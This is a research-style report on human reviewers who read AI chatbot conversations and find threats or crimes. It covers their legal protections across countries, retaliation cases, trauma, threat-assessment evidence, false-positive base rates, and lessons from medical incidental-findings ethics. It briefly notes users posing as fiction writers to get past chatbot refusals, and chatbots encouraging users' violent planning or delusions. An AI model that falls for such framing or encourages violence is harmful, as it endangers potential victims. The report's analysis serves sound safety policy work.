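|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Any employee | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they can report | A suspected violation of the law | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law |
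| Whom they can tell | The police or another government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another employee in the protected group who can investigate |

A "catastrophic risk" has to threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The AI model also has to give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. The definition might cover a user who is getting expert help from the model with a nerve agent, but it doesn't cover one who plans to shoot 60 people, because a human would be doing the shooting.

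The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that New York's whistleblower law covers reports of a danger to even one person. It also argues that California's maximum fine for retaliation, $10,000, is far too small to deter a company with revenue of more than $500 million. A dismissed employee can also sue for damages, which is probably the greater deterrent.

The reviewer's position would differ in other states. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court allowed an employee to sue after his employer fired him for helping the police investigate a colleague. Texas has no comparable general protection for private-sector employees, so a reviewer in Austin could be fired for the same phone call and have no claim unless a narrower law applied.

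### An employee in the European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects more kinds of worker than Californian law. It covers freelancers and people who work for subcontractors, so being paid by an outsourcing firm doesn't by itself exclude a rater in Berlin.

But the Directive covers only breaches of EU law in certain fields, such as financial services, product safety and data protection. The breach must also occur in the organisation where the person works or in another that they deal with through work. A user's plan to burn down a house meets neither condition, because arson isn't one of the fields and the user isn't an organisation. The rater could therefore be protected for reporting that her company was mishandling users' data, yet unprotected for reporting that a user was about to kill someone.

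EU countries can offer more protection than the Directive requires, and most require employers to justify a dismissal. German law requires people to report certain planned crimes, and a German court would be unlikely to let an employer fire someone for obeying that law. The EU's rules on trade secrets also excuse a person who reveals illegal activity to protect the public interest, even if the employer isn't responsible for that activity.

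Britain, which left the EU before it had to apply the Directive, has a law that fits reviewers better. It protects workers who disclose that someone has committed a crime or is likely to commit one. In 2008 an appeal tribunal held that the criminal doesn't have to be the employer, in a case about a teacher who had told the police about a man wanted over a rape. Workers who go to the police must meet extra conditions, which are easier to meet if they have already told their employer.

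### Contractors in Kenya and on gig platforms

A rater employed by an outsourcing firm in Nairobi has some protection against unfair dismissal. Kenya's Employment Act requires an employer to have a valid reason and forbids firing someone for making a well-founded complaint against the employer, but it has no similar rule for reporting an AI company's user to the police. Kenya's Bribery Act protects people who report corruption, so it wouldn't help a rater who reported a murder plan. A rater fired for such a report could still argue that the dismissal was unfair, particularly if Kenyan law required the report, but would need a judge to extend general principles to a new situation.

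Freelancers are in a weaker position because employment laws mostly don't apply to them. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California whistleblower law, including SB 53, leaves out contractors. Early drafts of SB 53 mentioned them, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The omission is serious because so many of the people who read users' conversations are contractors.

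A freelancer in California can argue that she is an employee. The state presumes that workers are employees unless the company proves that they are independent, partly by showing that it doesn't control how they work. This may be difficult for a platform that dictates how raters grade each reply and times them. But the freelancer would have to win that argument before a court considered why she lost her work. A platform can also stop offering her tasks without dismissing her or giving a reason, which makes retaliation much harder to show.

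### What has happened to workers who spoke out

In February 2026, workers in Nairobi told two Swedish newspapers that they had been labelling private footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses for AI training, including footage of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. They worked for Sama, an outsourcing company whose contracts typically included confidentiality agreements. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* (2026) reports that the workers had no way to flag footage they thought was recorded without consent.

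Less than two months after the story appeared, Meta ended its contract with Sama. On 16 April, Sama gave 1,108 workers six days' notice of redundancy. Meta said Sama didn't meet its standards, but declined to say which ones. Sama said it was "surprised and disappointed" and that nobody had told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, who co-founded the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of retaliating against the workers. Meta did not respond to the accusation.

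The timing and Meta's refusal to give details make retaliation plausible, but they don't prove it. Meta may have found real problems at Sama when it looked into the story, or may have wanted to distance itself from an embarrassing supplier. Whatever the reason, most of the people who lost their jobs can't have been the newspapers' sources, so a rater considering a report has to think about colleagues too. Whistleblower laws mostly stop employers from punishing their own staff. Sama was the employer here, so these laws are badly suited to a case where the client ends its contract with the whole company.

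The workers spoke to journalists about privacy, so the case doesn't show what would happen to a rater who told the police about a crime. A police report would embarrass the AI company less, unless the public learned that the company had refused to make the report itself.

In another dispute, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the end of September 2026. The company told CBS News that they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), they had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation.

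One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote in a post that he believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety" over its near-term interests (quoted in Jamaica Observer's *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*, 2026). In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they followed the company's norms at the time and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

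Outsiders can't yet tell whose account is right. The researchers weren't reviewing users' conversations or reporting a crime, but a reviewer who called the police could end up in the same argument. She would say the company fired her for reporting a danger, and the company would say it fired her for taking confidential information outside its procedures. If senior researchers who say they worked with board members on these matters can't tell which disclosures are allowed, a rater paid by the task is unlikely to know.

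Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, makes a similar claim in a California lawsuit. He says the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to its leaders about safety (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). His case is about Grok's design, not a user, so it is closer to the employer misconduct that whistleblower laws were written for.

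### Psychological harm

Reviewers can also be harmed by what they read, whether or not they ever report anything. Most research on this harm concerns content moderators, who remove violent and sexual material from social media. A doctor assessed 144 former Facebook moderators in Kenya and found severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder in 81% of them. The figure comes from medical reports that the moderators' lawyers filed in December 2024 in a lawsuit against Meta and Sama over working conditions, although The Next Web attributes it to a 2022 Time magazine investigation. The moderators were plaintiffs who had volunteered for assessment, and there was no comparison group, so we can't infer from the figure how common the disorder is among moderators generally. It is still strong evidence that many of those assessed were seriously ill.

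Ruth Spence and colleagues at Middlesex University surveyed 213 moderators for a study published in 2024. More than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing material more often tended to be more distressed. This is consistent with the material causing the harm, but a survey taken at one point in time can't rule out other explanations. People who are struggling may also be more or less likely to respond.

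Reading is probably easier to bear than watching video, but it isn't harmless. Time reported in 2023 that Sama workers in Kenya had labelled text for OpenAI, including descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture, for less than $2 an hour. All four workers Time interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. Sama said they could see therapists individually and in groups, and it ended the contract eight months early. A safety reviewer who reads flagged conversations all day does comparable work. A rater who checks cover letters will see far less of this material but won't be expecting it.

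In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit on behalf of more than 10,000 American moderators, without admitting wrongdoing. Each would receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosed condition could receive more. The settlement also required regular access to counsellors, and tools that mute videos and show them in black and white. In Kenya, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2024 that moderators could sue Meta there even though Sama had employed them. That ruling could matter to raters in Nairobi too, because it means an outsourcing contract doesn't automatically protect the American company from being sued.

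There is some evidence that showing images in black and white helps reviewers. In 2019, researchers at Google tested it on people doing real moderation work and found that it reduced the images' emotional effect, while blurring the whole image made the job harder. An AI company could use the same setting for photographs that users upload. It doesn't help with text, but software could warn reviewers about what a conversation contains and let them decline it.

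Companies should be wary of relying on a single counselling session after a shocking case. Trials of one-off debriefing after other kinds of trauma found that it didn't prevent post-traumatic stress disorder. People who already have the disorder need treatment such as trauma-focused therapy, which a freelancer paid by the task may have to find and pay for alone.

In the Middlesex survey, the link between exposure and distress was weaker among moderators who had supportive colleagues and among those who heard that their work mattered. A rater working alone at home may have neither. An AI company could help by telling reviewers, at least in outline, what happened to the conversations they escalated. The reviewer in San Francisco might not have called the police if her manager had explained why he thought the warehouse fire was invented.

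## How well can reviewers tell a real threat from fiction, jokes and anger?

The manager who thought a user had made up the warehouse fire may have been right. AI companies haven't published comparisons of their reviewers' decisions with what users went on to do, so outsiders can't tell how often such judgements are correct. The best evidence comes from research on attackers and psychiatric patients, and from studies of how consistently people and software label violent text.

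### How threat assessment works

Threat assessment is a structured judgement of whether a person is moving towards violence. Assessors consider the person's behaviour and circumstances as well as their words.

Much of the method comes from the US Secret Service, which protects the president. In the 1990s Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil studied 83 people who had attacked a public figure in the United States or come close to doing so. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or the police. Assessors therefore distinguish between making a threat and posing one. Someone who writes furious letters to a senator every week may never attempt an attack.

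Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "Dana got me sacked and then she laughed about it." An assessor can't tell much from that sentence alone, and would look through the user's other messages for four things:

- **A grievance**, meaning a sense of having been wronged. One bad evening is less worrying than a month of messages about Dana.
- **Signs of planning**, such as "Which level of the car park has no cameras?"
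- **Access to weapons**, such as "My uncle never locks his gun cupboard."
- **Leakage**, which means revealing an intention to someone other than the target, as in "That whole office is going to remember Friday."

Many people hold grudges, and millions of Americans own guns, so the assessor looks at how the signs combine and whether they are getting worse. A user who complains about Dana in May, asks about cameras in June and mentions the gun cupboard in July seems to be turning a grievance into a plan. The assessor would also ask what might hold him back, such as a new job or a daughter he sees at weekends. Suicidal thoughts make the case more serious, because prison doesn't deter someone who expects to die.

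### What attackers did before they attacked

*A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), done for the FBI, used police files to examine 63 people who carried out shootings in public places in the United States between 2000 and 2013. It left out spontaneous attacks, such as fights that escalated.

| What the researchers found | Share of the 63 shooters |
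|---|---|
| An identifiable grievance | 79% |
| At least one victim the shooter had specifically targeted | 64% |
| Leakage of an intention to commit violence | 56% |
| Suicidal thoughts or behaviour before the attack | 48% |
| A threat to the target, or a confrontation | 35% |
| Unusual interest in guns or use of them | 21% |

Of the 34 shooters whose planning time the researchers could establish, about three-quarters had planned for a week or more. A company that waits until an attack is hours away would miss much of the time when someone could have intervened.

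Other people had noticed something worrying about every shooter, but Silver and colleagues found no bystander who had reported leakage to the police. They suggest bystanders may have feared overreacting.

Of the 22 shooters who threatened or confronted a target, only three did so in writing or electronically. The researchers point out that a written threat tends to bring police and tighter security, which an attacker doesn't want. This doesn't show that attackers rarely confide in chatbots. The target never sees what someone types to ChatGPT, so a message there is more like a diary entry than a threatening letter. The study also ended long before people used chatbots this way.

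The Secret Service also studied 37 school attacks that took place between 1974 and 2000. In 81% of them, at least one other person had known what the attacker was thinking or planning. In 2021 it published a study of 67 school attack plots that people had stopped, often because a friend or classmate spoke up.

All these studies begin with people who attacked or seemed about to. They can show what share of attackers talked about violence beforehand, but a reviewer needs to know what share of people who talk about violence go on to attack, which can be very different. Suppose a country has 100 attackers in a year, and 56 of them revealed their intentions beforehand. If another five million people said similar things and did nothing, only about one in 90,000 of those who talked about violence went on to attack.

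The five million figure is invented, but violent thoughts are common. In 1993 the psychologists Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets reported that 73% of the men and 66% of the women in a survey of American students remembered at least one fantasy about killing someone. Silver and colleagues mostly didn't compare the shooters with other people, and they warn readers not to assume the behaviours have "predictive value".

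Studies of averted plots don't solve this problem, because some of the plotters would have backed out on their own and nobody knows which ones. Researchers also can't count the people who planned an attack, told nobody and gave up.

### How well do professionals predict violence?

Professionals who have met the person can predict violence better than chance, but not very well. In a 1993 study, Charles Lidz and colleagues followed patients from a psychiatric emergency department for six months. Of the patients whom clinicians had thought might become violent, 53% did, compared with 36% of similar patients who hadn't worried the clinicians.

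A 2012 review by Seena Fazel and colleagues combined data on 73 groups of people, almost 25,000 in all, whom professionals had rated for risk using structured tools. In the typical group, 41% of those rated moderate or high risk went on to commit violence. Low-risk ratings were more reliable, since 91% of the people who received them did not become violent. Many of the people studied were offenders or psychiatric patients, among whom violence is fairly common. Ordinary chatbot users are much less likely to attack anyone, so a moderate or high rating would be wrong far more often for them.

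### What a reviewer can't see

A chat reviewer has much less information than a clinician. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had the messages while the local police knew about the guns and the mental health crises, and an assessor would have wanted all of this information.

A reviewer usually doesn't know:

- whether the user owns a gun or could get one
- whether the user has a criminal record or has been violent before
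- what people close to the user have noticed
- what the user is doing on other websites, or on a second account
- how the user would answer if someone asked, "What did you mean by that?"

The third of these is a serious gap. In the FBI study, family members had noticed worrying behaviour in 68% of the shooters, but people who knew them online had noticed it in only 10%.

Even a direct statement about a weapon may be false. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He listed places she often went and described a plan to wait for her in a gym car park, shoot her if she rejected him and then kill himself. He also said he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun. OpenAI told the FBI, and the police arrested him. His lawyer later said he owned no guns, according to a Korean news report on the case,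 *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026).

No reviewer could have checked that. OpenAI was still right to report him, because he had a grievance, a named victim, a place and a deadline, and he could have bought a gun later. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

### Fiction, jokes and anger

Suppose a user asks, "How would Marcus get the shotgun into the theatre?" If the conversation already includes six chapters about Marcus, his bad knee and his dying mother, the user is almost certainly writing a novel. But some people claim to be writing fiction to get a chatbot to answer a question it would otherwise refuse, so the reviewer should look at what the user wants from the answer. A novelist needs a convincing scene and can invent the theatre, so most novelists don't need to know when the staff at a real theatre lock the side door. A user who asks for that detail and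 ignores the prose the chatbot offers is more worrying.

Even this isn't conclusive, because some crime writers research real buildings. Fazl Barez, who studies AI safety at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models can't "reliably" tell whether a conversation is hypothetical or likely to lead to harm. In remarks reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, he warned that a low threshold for flagging conversations could catch a writer working on a murder plot.

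A joking threat is often out of proportion to what provoked it. A reviewer could easily dismiss "If Kev microwaves fish again I'm burning this office down" if the user then asked for a lunch recipe, but less easily if the user had asked the day before how quickly carpet burns. The police can learn little from a later claim to have been joking, such as the one made by the man Anthropic reported in San Francisco, because a guilty person would say the same.

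Reviewers may best judge an angry threat by what the user writes after the anger has had time to fade. A user who writes "I could strangle my sister" and an hour later wants help with an apology was probably venting. A user who brings her up every night and starts asking about her routine needs a closer look. A safety reviewer can check for this if the company shows them the user's earlier conversations, but a rater who sees only one conversation usually can't.

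These clues are based more on common sense than on science. A reviewer can use them to decide which conversations to escalate, but shouldn't treat a missing clue as proof that the user is harmless.

### How often do people agree about a message?

If two trained people read the same message and disagree about whether it is dangerous, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

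Kappa is useful because it accounts for agreement by chance, which can make simple percentages misleading. Suppose two reviewers each call 10 out of 100 chats threatening. If they chose those 10 at random, they would still agree on about 82 of the 100, mostly because both would call most chats harmless. If they actually agree on 92, kappa is (92 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or about 0.56. They then agree on only six of the ten chats that each considers threatening, although a kappa of 0.56 may sound respectable.

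*Paved with True Intents* (2026) reported a kappa of 0.55 for agreement between people judging whether prompts to a chatbot were harmful, based on 225 prompts that at least two people had labelled. The researchers had chosen borderline prompts that a strong AI filter had misclassified. People would presumably agree more about ordinary prompts, but a company most needs human judgement for borderline messages.

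People do somewhat better with violent hate speech, though this depends on the language. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators separated violent from non-violent hate in social media posts. Their agreement (kappa) averaged 0.67 but ranged from 0.45 to 0.79 across languages. A company that has tested its reviewers only in English shouldn't assume they are equally consistent in other languages.

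The study closest to a reviewer's real work is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots that they said had harmed them psychologically. A Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, processed each message along with the three before it and marked those that seemed to show users expressing violent thoughts. The researchers then checked 133 of the marked messages and agreed with the model on 82 of them (62%).

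The model was therefore wrong more than a third of the time, even though Moore and colleagues had set a high threshold to avoid false positives. Its task was also easier than a safety reviewer's, because it only had to recognise a violent thought, not predict whether anyone would act on it. All 19 people showed signs of delusional thinking. Violent thoughts may be rarer among ordinary users, in which case a larger share of the model's marks would be wrong. Newer models may do better.

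One of the 19 users believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die. That user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. A reviewer who asked only whether the user would attack OpenAI could have missed that the user was the person in most danger.

More context seems to help software. OpenAI found that giving ChatGPT summaries of safety-related material from a user's earlier conversations improved its safe-response performance by 52% in cases involving harm to others. But the test measured how well ChatGPT replied, not whether it correctly identified dangerous people.

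Two reviewers who agree can both be wrong, for example by mistaking a thriller for a real plan. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to find out what users did after writing the messages, and none of these studies did this.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even very accurate software will mostly flag harmless people if real attackers are rare enough. The figures in this illustration are invented, except for the number of users, which is roughly what OpenAI reported in September 2026.

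Suppose that 120 of 1.2 billion users, or 1 in 10 million, are planning violence. Suppose also that the software flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 of everyone else. Reviewers then read every flagged conversation, keep 90% of the real cases and dismiss 99% of the false ones.

| | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 120 | About 1.2 billion | 0.00001% |
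| Users the software flags | 108 | About 12,000 | 0.9% |
| Users the reviewers keep | 97 | About 120 | 45% |

More than 99% of the software's flags are wrong, despite its low error rate. Human review removes most of the false flags, but just over half of the people still flagged afterward are harmless. The company also missed 23 people who were planning violence. The software didn't flag 12 of them, and reviewers dismissed the other 11.

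If reviewers dismiss 90% of the false flags instead of 99%, they still suspect 97 of the people planning violence, but they also suspect about 1,200 others. Only 7.5% of their suspects, or about one in 13, are planning violence. This could easily happen at a company whose reviewers worry much more about missing an attack than about accusing someone wrongly.

Reviewers would struggle to dismiss 99% of false flags. Reading 12,000 conversations at ten minutes each would take one person about a year of full-time work, and the Pulitzer Center described a tiny OpenAI team that was already overwhelmed. Reviewers may also make the same mistakes as the software, since a realistic first-person thriller that fools the software could fool a tired reviewer too.

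It is a coincidence that the 217 people left in the first version are close in number to the 200-odd referrals OpenAI made between July and September 2026, and it doesn't suggest that 45% of those referrals were correct. Rijo notes that the company didn't say how many users or conversations the referrals came from.

### When reviewers miss a real threat

Eight people died in Tumbler Ridge after OpenAI decided that Van Rootselaar's messages didn't justify a referral. In Mother Jones's *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*, threat assessment experts said that attackers often get around technology companies' restrictions and keep planning. They also described cases in which a chatbot had encouraged a user's violent planning and people had intervened before anyone got hurt. Such cases suggest that early reports can work, although those users might never have attacked.

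A referral can also fail after it reaches the police. In September 2017, a YouTube user called Nikolas Cruz wrote that he was going to be "a professional school shooter". A man in Mississippi reported the comment to the FBI, which said it couldn't identify who had written it. In January 2018, someone who knew Cruz warned the FBI about his guns and his desire to kill people, but the FBI didn't pass the warning to its Miami office. The next month, Cruz killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida.

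Unlike the man in Mississippi, an AI company may know the email address and internet address behind an account. A referral that includes them gives the police a much better chance of finding the right person.

### When the user is innocent

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where software flagged them as child sexual abuse material. Google has people check such flags, but it still closed his account and reported him. He lost his emails, family photographs and his phone number, which Google also provided.

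The San Francisco police got warrants for his data and concluded that he had committed no crime. The investigator couldn't reach him at first because his phone number and email no longer worked. Even after the police cleared him, Google refused to restore his account, as Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in 2022.

The nurse's request explained the pictures, but it wasn't visible in them. Google's human check didn't catch the software's mistake, so an AI company shouldn't assume that its own reviewers will catch every one. It also needs an appeals process in which someone looks at new evidence. A police decision that nobody committed a crime is about the strongest new evidence an appeal could include.

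A misread joke can have worse consequences. In 2013 Justin Carter, an 18-year-old in Texas, wrote on Facebook during an argument about a video game that he would shoot up a kindergarten. His family said he had added "lol" and "jk" (just kidding). A stranger in Canada reported him, and he spent about five months in jail before an anonymous donor paid his $500,000 bail.

Losing an account does less harm than being arrested but will probably be much more common. ChatGPT now cuts off chats that seem fixated on violence, so a novelist writing about a serial killer could be cut off repeatedly, and OpenAI might then suspend the account.

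### How many online tips help the police?

The best figures are for child sexual abuse material, which is generally easier to verify than a threat. Irish police received 4,192 reports from NCMEC in 2020. They found that 852 (20%) involved illegal material and 471 (11%) did not. In the United States, estimates of the share of NCMEC's reports that lead to an arrest have ranged from about 5% to 8%. A correct tip can fail to lead to an arrest, for example if it contains too little information to identify the suspect.

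Tips about violence may be more useful when they come from people who know the person reported. Elyse Thulin and colleagues studied a system that lets pupils in one American state report concerns anonymously by app, website or phone. It received about 18,000 tips over four years, about a tenth of which involved guns. The organisers credit the system with preventing six planned school attacks. That is a tiny fraction of the tips, but many of the others concerned bullying or suicide, and tips that lead to help for a suicidal teenager are useful too.

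Successes are hard to count because a referral that prevents a murder can look the same as one that sends the police to a harmless person. In both cases officers visit and nobody dies. The Florida analyst's guilty plea doesn't prove that he would have killed his former girlfriend. If the Florida woman whom Anthropic reported for threatening a sheriff's office never attacks anyone, we won't know whether the arrest stopped her or she was only venting.

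How accurate reviewers need to be depends partly on what the police do with a referral. In the version of the illustration with less careful reviewers, officers would visit about 12 harmless people for every one who was planning violence. A good chance of preventing a school shooting would easily justify 12 polite doorstep conversations, but armed raids would be much harder to justify because officers could kill an innocent person in any of them.

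## What do medicine's rules on incidental findings offer?

A rater who finds a confession while checking a cover letter is in a similar position to a psychologist who notices a lump while scanning healthy students' brains for a memory study. The lump could be a tumour or a harmless oddity. The psychologist isn't a doctor, and the student came to help with research, not for a check-up. Medical researchers have had much longer than AI raters have to work out what to do about such findings.

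*Anticipate and Communicate* (Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, 2013) describes two real cases. In the first, a researcher saw a mass in the scan of a medical student who had volunteered for a study like the psychologist's. Doctors treated it, and she credits the discovery with saving her life. In the second, a woman learned that she had a small brain tumour after she collapsed while running a marathon. She and her doctors decided to monitor it, and almost ten years later she was still anxious about it, although it might never affect her health.

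### Confirm the finding, then weigh it

*Managing Incidental Findings in Human Subjects Research* (Wolf, Lawrenz and colleagues, 2008) recommends that the psychologist first check that the scan belongs to this student and that the machine worked properly. She should then show it to a neuroradiologist, a doctor who specialises in brain scans, without revealing whose it is. The neuroradiologist only has to say whether the lump looks suspicious and important enough to mention, not make a diagnosis. A research assistant who spots the lump should promptly tell the psychologist, who leads the study and makes the final decision.

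That decision depends on how much good it would do the student to know.

| Benefit of telling the participant | Type of finding | Example | What the researcher should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | A condition that is likely to be fatal, or a grave one that doctors can prevent or ease | A brain tumour | Offer to disclose it |
| Possible | A serious condition that nobody can prevent or ease, but that the participant would probably want to know about | A gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease | Disclose or withhold it |
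| Unlikely | A condition that isn't serious, or a finding whose importance is unknown | An unusually sized amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain | Withhold it |

Researchers should ask participants before the study which kinds of finding they want to hear about, because some people would rather not know. If the student asked not to be told, but the lump looks deadly and treatable, the psychologist can ask again without revealing what she has seen. Wolf and colleagues also want her to tell the student directly, not through the student's doctor, so that the student keeps control of the information.

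Wolf and colleagues limited their recommendations to physical and genetic findings. They excluded signs of abuse or suicidal feelings, which may be harder to establish and which the law may require researchers to report. Chat reviewers mostly find things of this kind, so applying the framework to chat review extends it beyond its original scope.

### Planning for what you can expect to find

The Presidential Commission distinguished findings that researchers can anticipate from those they can't. Anyone who scans enough brains will find a tumour, so the psychologist should decide what to do about tumours before she scans anyone, and have an ethics board approve the plan. She also needs a general procedure for findings she can't anticipate, including which experts to consult. She should explain both to participants before they agree to take part.

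The Commission gave similar advice to companies that sell medical tests directly to the public. It said they should tell customers what they might discover and which findings they won't disclose. These companies resemble AI companies more than a university does.

An AI company can anticipate findings such as threats, confessions and illegal images. When hundreds of contractors read real conversations, some of them are certain to come across a crime, even if none of them is looking for one. A company that hasn't told its raters what to do has failed to plan for this. Companies should also tell users, in a place where they will see it, that people read some conversations and may report a danger.

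### Is there a duty to look?

Noticing a lump is different from searching every scan for one. Wolf and colleagues think researchers generally have no duty to search, because the purpose of research is to gain knowledge and a psychologist can't read a scan as a neuroradiologist would. But they think a researcher who is also the participant's doctor must spot what a competent doctor would. The Presidential Commission also rejected a duty to search, warning that it could undermine research.

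When a laboratory reads a patient's genes to explain one illness, however, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommends that it also check a fixed list of genes linked to other serious conditions. The Commission calls the results of this search "secondary" findings because the laboratory was looking for them. The College's list had 56 genes in 2013 (*Certain vs. uncertain actionable secondary findings*), and the 2025 version has 84 (*Inherited burden for disease predisposition in diverse populations*). About 3–4% of people tested have a finding that the laboratory should report (*Second-Tier Whole Exome Sequencing Following Abnormal Newborn Screening*).

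Lee, Abul-Husn and colleagues (2025) explain in *ACMG SF v3.3 list for reporting of secondary findings* that a gene can go on the list only if it is linked with a serious disease and doctors have an established way to prevent or greatly reduce the harm. They turned down one gene linked with blood cancers partly because there was little evidence that regular blood tests would help the people who carry it. Laboratories should not report variants whose significance is uncertain. Following the list is voluntary, and the European and Canadian genetics societies oppose routine searching, according to *Reporting practices for secondary findings among ERN GENTURIS member institutions*.

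A safety reviewer works from something like the genetics list, because the company has decided in advance what to search for. Before the company adds another crime to its list, it should ask whether finding that crime would do any good. Software could probably find thousands of people who admit to buying cannabis, but reporting them would protect almost nobody. A rater is more like the psychologist, and has no duty to search for crimes but must not ignore one that is in plain view.

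Some philosophers think researchers should have to search brain scans for incidental findings. *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies* (Nix, 2026) describes an argument for this by Koplin and colleagues, based on the duty of easy rescue. If you see a drunken man lying face down in a puddle, you should turn his head, because it takes almost no effort and saves his life. Koplin and colleagues argue that researchers should search scans for the same reason.

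Nix replies that searching scans isn't easy and doesn't reliably rescue people. It takes expensive specialists, who raise many false alarms, and even a correct finding may not help. In one study of 98 people with a certain kind of brain cyst and no symptoms, 93 still hadn't needed surgery ten years later. Nix's argument is the better one, and the evidence on false alarms is strong.

### How many suspicious scans turn out to be serious?

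Brain scans often show something unexpected but rarely reveal serious disease. *Potentially serious incidental findings on brain and body magnetic resonance imaging* (Gibson, Paul and colleagues, 2018) cites a review in which 22% of brain MRI scans had any incidental finding. In the paper's own analysis, which covered only people without symptoms, 1.4% had a potentially serious finding. Only five studies had systematically followed people up after scans of the brain or of the brain and body. Of the 234 people in those studies, 48 had a serious condition and 69 didn't. The other 117 had no clear diagnosis, mostly because their doctors had chosen to wait and see.

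UK Biobank, a large British health study, tested two ways of handling these findings on the first 1,000 people it scanned (Gibson, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2018, *Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging*). In the first, the radiographers who operated the scanners flagged anything worrying they happened to notice, and a radiologist checked those scans. In the second, radiologists examined everyone's scans.

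| | Radiographer flags, radiologist confirms | Radiologists examine every scan |
|---|---|---|
| People with a potentially serious finding, all scans | 18 | 179 |
| Of these, people with a serious diagnosis | 5 | 21 |
| People with a potentially serious finding, brain scan only | 4 | 18 |
| Of these, people with a serious diagnosis | 2 | 4 |

UK Biobank told all 179 people. Twelve people whose findings turned out not to be serious had an invasive procedure or operation, as did 11 with a serious diagnosis. Of the 124 people who answered questions about the wider effects, 21 reported an impact on their emotional wellbeing or their family's, and 11 on their insurance or finances. One participant with a serious diagnosis felt "mugged by medical technology". Even so, 142 out of 145 were glad that UK Biobank had told them. Among their family doctors, 35 of the 86 who gave an opinion thought the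 patient had experienced more harm than benefit.

UK Biobank kept the radiographer system, even though it had missed 16 of the 21 serious conditions. Gibson and colleagues argue that a missed disease leaves people no worse off than before the scan, whereas a false alarm can harm them. If the results held for all 100,000 people UK Biobank planned to scan, examining every scan would cause about 15,800 false alarms, compared with 1,300 under the radiographer system.

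A rater's position is much like a radiographer's. UK Biobank told its radiographers to flag anything concerning they noticed, without either searching for abnormalities or avoiding looking. They flagged 66 people, and radiologists dismissed 48 of those flags. This supports letting raters report concerns freely, as long as someone with more expertise checks them before anyone calls the police. It also suggests that the company shouldn't assume a conversation is safe because a rater didn't flag it.

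UK Biobank's choice to accept more missed cases is harder to apply to AI companies. Its participants agreed to the system, and the same people who risk an undetected tumour also avoid needless operations. When an AI company misses a threat, the victim may be someone who has never used a chatbot. But false alarms are probably a bigger problem for AI companies, because planned violence is much rarer among users than serious disease is among people in their sixties.

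### What has the user entrusted to the company?

Henry Richardson, a philosopher, and Leah Belsky offer a different basis for a researcher's duties, which they call "partial entrustment". They think a researcher owes participants less than a doctor owes patients, but more than a stranger would. According to *A Just Standard*, they reason that people who join a study become vulnerable by letting researchers examine their bodies and private information, so the researchers take on some responsibility for what they discover.

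To work out what a researcher owes, they first ask whether the problem falls within what the participant entrusted. *Engaging with research ethics in central Francophone Africa* gives the example of a study of malaria prevention, whose researchers presumably aren't responsible for participants' teeth. If the problem does fall within it, the strength of the duty depends on five things:

- **Vulnerability:** how badly off the participant would be without help
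- **Dependence:** whether the participant could get help elsewhere
- **Depth:** how long and close the relationship has been
- **Gratitude:** how much the researcher owes the participant for taking part
- **Cost:** how much money, time and effort it would take to help

Suppose a safety reviewer opens a flagged conversation and reads, "He choked me again last night, do I need a doctor?" The user has told the company about her injury, so the injury is part of what she has entrusted to it. She could die without help, and she may have told nobody else. If the reviewer can see months of earlier messages about the man, her relationship with the company has some depth, though it runs in only one direction. Making sure she gets the number of a domestic violence service would burden the company very little. The company therefore has a fairly strong duty to help her, which the reviewer carries out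 on its behalf.

A rater who reads the same message has a much shallower connection with her, perhaps only one conversation with no name attached. But the company is using her words to improve its product, so it has more reason to be grateful to her than when it only checks for misuse. The rater can't contact her, so the easiest way to help is to tell someone who can.

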